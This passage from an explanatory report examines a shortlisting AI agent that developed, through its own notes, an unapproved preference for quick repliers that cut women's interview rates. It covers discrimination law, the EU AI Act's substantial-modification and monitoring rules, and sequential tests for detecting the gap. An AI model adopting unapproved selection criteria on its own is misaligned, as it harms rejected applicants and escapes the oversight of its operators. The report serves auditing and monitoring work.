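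Whichever procedure the company chooses, it will learn nothing about slow repliers unless it invites some of them. Lee and colleagues, whose simulated lender made more money by granting some experimental loans, also set out the legal objections to such decisions. Experimental decisions treat similar people differently, and in employment the losses they cause may be unjustified or even illegal. They consider the legal concerns greatest when the stakes are high, when treating similar people alike is crucial, and when there are few decisions to learn from.

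If the number of interviews is fixed, each experimental invitation takes a place from another applicant. Suppose the company reserves 50 of its 510 places for a draw among the applicants the agent would have rejected. The 50 lowest-ranked applicants the agent would have invited then miss out, including a father who replied at once.

The father would find it hard to win a discrimination claim. A draw that ignores sex treats men and women alike. Men would lose slightly more places than women because the agent invited more of them, but the disadvantage is small, and the company has a real need for information that its records cannot supply. However, the company would struggle to show that the draw is necessary, because it could interview fifty extra people instead, and then nobody would lose a place. If it can afford 560 interviews, it has no good justification for the draw.

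The company must also be careful how it chooses the people to learn about. Lee and colleagues suggest exploring more where the model is less certain, and they distinguish this from favouring minority groups. That distinction holds if the company is uncertain about slow repliers and invites slow repliers of both sexes. But if it calculates its uncertainty about women as a group and invites more women for that reason, a British tribunal would probably regard this as selecting by sex, even if the purpose was statistical.

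A small draw would also be slow. If recruiters hire a fifth of those they meet, fifty experimental invitations a quarter would produce ten recruits. The retention trial needs about 90 recruits in each group to detect a 20-point difference, so it would take more than two years. The company could answer the same question sooner by hiding reply times from the agent for two quarters, and no applicant would lose an interview to a lottery. A draw makes more sense afterwards, as a permanent check on whatever preference the agent develops next. The company should then tell applicants about it. Lee and colleagues cite research suggesting that people judge a random procedure partly by how familiar it is, which favours an ordinary lottery over hidden randomness in a model.

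### What the AI Act requires when a system changes

The EU's AI Act deals with changes to a system mainly through duties on its provider. Before a high-risk system such as a hiring tool goes on the market, its provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. A later "substantial modification" legally makes it a new system, which needs a new assessment. According to Schnurr, a change is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. An employer that makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

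Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings. That is likely to be a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer regularly retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups.
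- The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlisting threshold through settings that the supplier provides.
- The supplier replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

When a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, as long as they stay within the limits set there. Providers therefore have a reason to describe expected changes broadly. A provider might write that its agent "adapts to recruiters' feedback", and the two-hour preference could then count as a planned change. Schnurr wants the European Commission to publish criteria for substantial modifications, including significant effects on bias, and examples of changes that do and do not count. His paper belongs to a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which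 have an interest in predictable rules, but stricter criteria on bias would also help applicants.

A planned change under the AI Act still needs a justification under discrimination law. The mother's claim depends on how the agent's decisions affected women, and the supplier's paperwork is not a defence to it.

The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after they go on sale. Article 72, as adopted (European Union, 2024), requires them to have a written monitoring plan and, where relevant, to analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. Deployers will have to monitor the system in use, following the provider's instructions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) dropped the compulsory template for the plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, before the main duties on hiring tools begin on 2 December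 2027.

Many systems will escape those duties for longer. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market on that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amended text does not settle whether an agent that rewrites its own notes has changed its design. It probably has not, because taking notes is part of the design. A private employer's agent that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore keep developing new preferences without coming under the Act. A supplier that wants to stay outside the Act also has a reason not to redesign its product, even to make it fairer.

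*Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026), a student paper, argues that the Act leaves a gap in regulating emergent bias, which develops while a system is in use. It concludes that the Act can reduce technical bias but that existing equality law still has to decide what counts as discrimination. Equality law matters even more for a company that recruits only in Britain, because the Act normally affects it only through a supplier that also sells in the EU.

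### Why checking every week produces false alarms

Neither equality law nor the AI Act specifies how often a company must test its agent. More frequent testing raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the agent treats men and women alike and the company tests each week's new applicants at the 5% level. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%.

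It could test the running total each week instead. Each total contains most of the same people as the last, so the chance of a false alarm over a year is lower, at about one in three, but still far above 5%. Staff who keep investigating false alarms will start to ignore alarms, and a claimant's expert who tests the data 52 times could find a significant result by chance and show it to the tribunal.

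The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 52 tests, the company raises an alarm only if a gap that large would arise by chance less than about one time in a thousand, which means a z-score above 3.3 instead of 1.96. The chance of any false alarm in the year is then at most 5%.

This makes real problems harder to detect. Each week's data covers about 77 men and 77 women, and a nine-point gap between groups of that size typically produces a z-score of only 1.3. The corrected weekly test would have about a 2% chance of catching the third-quarter gap in any given week, and about a 25% chance over the whole quarter. If the company instead tests once a quarter, on the full quarter's figures, it needs a z-score of only 2.5. That test would almost certainly catch the third-quarter gap, but not until the end of the quarter.

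### A test that allows any number of looks

A sequential test avoids this choice. It adds up evidence as it arrives and stays valid however often someone checks the result. In one version, the company pairs each man who applies with a woman who applies at about the same time. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets 10% of their current money on the man in each pair. The gambler wins the amount staked if the agent invites only the man and loses it if the agent invites only the woman. If the agent invites both or neither, the gambler's money stays the same.

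After n pairs the gambler has

W = (1 + 0.1 × d₁) × (1 + 0.1 × d₂) × … × (1 + 0.1 × dₙ)

where d is 1 for a pair in which the agent invited only the man, −1 if it invited only the woman, and 0 otherwise.

If the agent treats men and women alike, each bet is as likely to lose as to win, so the gambler's money stays at £1 on average, however long the game lasts. Suppose the gambler goes home on reaching £20. If that happened more than one time in twenty, the average would be above £1, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of ever reaching £20 is therefore at most 5%. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939:

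P(W ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α = 0.05, the alarm sounds at £20. The company can check the results after every pair, stop when it likes or carry on for years. It may also vary the stake, as long as it sets each stake before seeing that pair's result.

In the first quarter the agent invited only the man in about 215 pairs and only the woman in about 200. The gambler ended the quarter with 56p. In the second quarter the numbers were 225 and 175, and the gambler's money grew to about £11. If the third quarter's results arrived evenly, the money passed £20 early in the second week, nearly three months before the quarterly report. It reached about £14,000 by the end of the quarter.

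The gambler in this example bets only that men do better. To watch for a gap in either direction, the company can give 50p to this gambler and 50p to another who bets that women do better, and raise the alarm when they hold £20 in total. That delays the alarm by about a week. The company can also start a new bet for each version of the agent, but it must then divide the 5% among the versions it expects to use. Lear and Zhang describe a related tool by Henzinger and others, a monitor that reassesses a system's fairness with every event.

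Like ordinary tests, sequential tests will eventually raise an alarm over even a tiny gap if there are enough applicants. They also measure the whole gap, including any part that comes from a requirement nobody challenges. After an alarm, the company still has to find out whether the gap matters and what caused it.

### When to redo the justification

Statistics should not be the only trigger for a review. The company should also review the justification when any of these happens:

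- Somebody changes the model, instructions or tools, or the agent's notes contain a new reason for preferring some applicants.
- The job changes, or a different mix of people starts to apply.
- A fairer or cheaper way of choosing becomes available, since necessity depends on the alternatives.
- A rejected applicant complains with a plausible explanation.
- A year has passed since the last review.

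The review can be partial. Schnurr notes that under EU product safety guidance a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification doesn't affect. Likewise, if only the agent's tools have changed, the company can keep its evidence that prompt service matters, but it has to measure the gap between men and women again.

Four of these signals can be checked against the shortlisting agent's three quarters:

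| Signal | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes contain a preference nobody approved | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Quarterly gap has a probability below 1.25% (5% shared among four tests) | No, 46% | Yes, 1.2% | Yes |
| Sequential test reaches £20 | No, 56p | No, about £11 | Yes, in the second week |
| Women's rate falls below four-fifths of men's | No, 0.95 | No, 0.83 | Yes, 0.70 |

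The statistics only just met the threshold for a review at the end of the second quarter. A company that relied on the four-fifths rule would have waited another three months. The agent's notes gave the earliest signal and were the easiest to check. Anyone who read them in the first quarter would probably have seen that the agent had begun to favour quick replies, and could have asked whether reply speed was relevant to the job before the statistics showed a problem.

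If the company had hidden reply times after the second quarter, about 36 more women would have had interviews in the third. A tribunal that hears a claim from one of the women the agent rejected that quarter can ask why the company did not act. The company must prove its rule was necessary on the day it applied it, so saying that it had not looked would be a poor answer.
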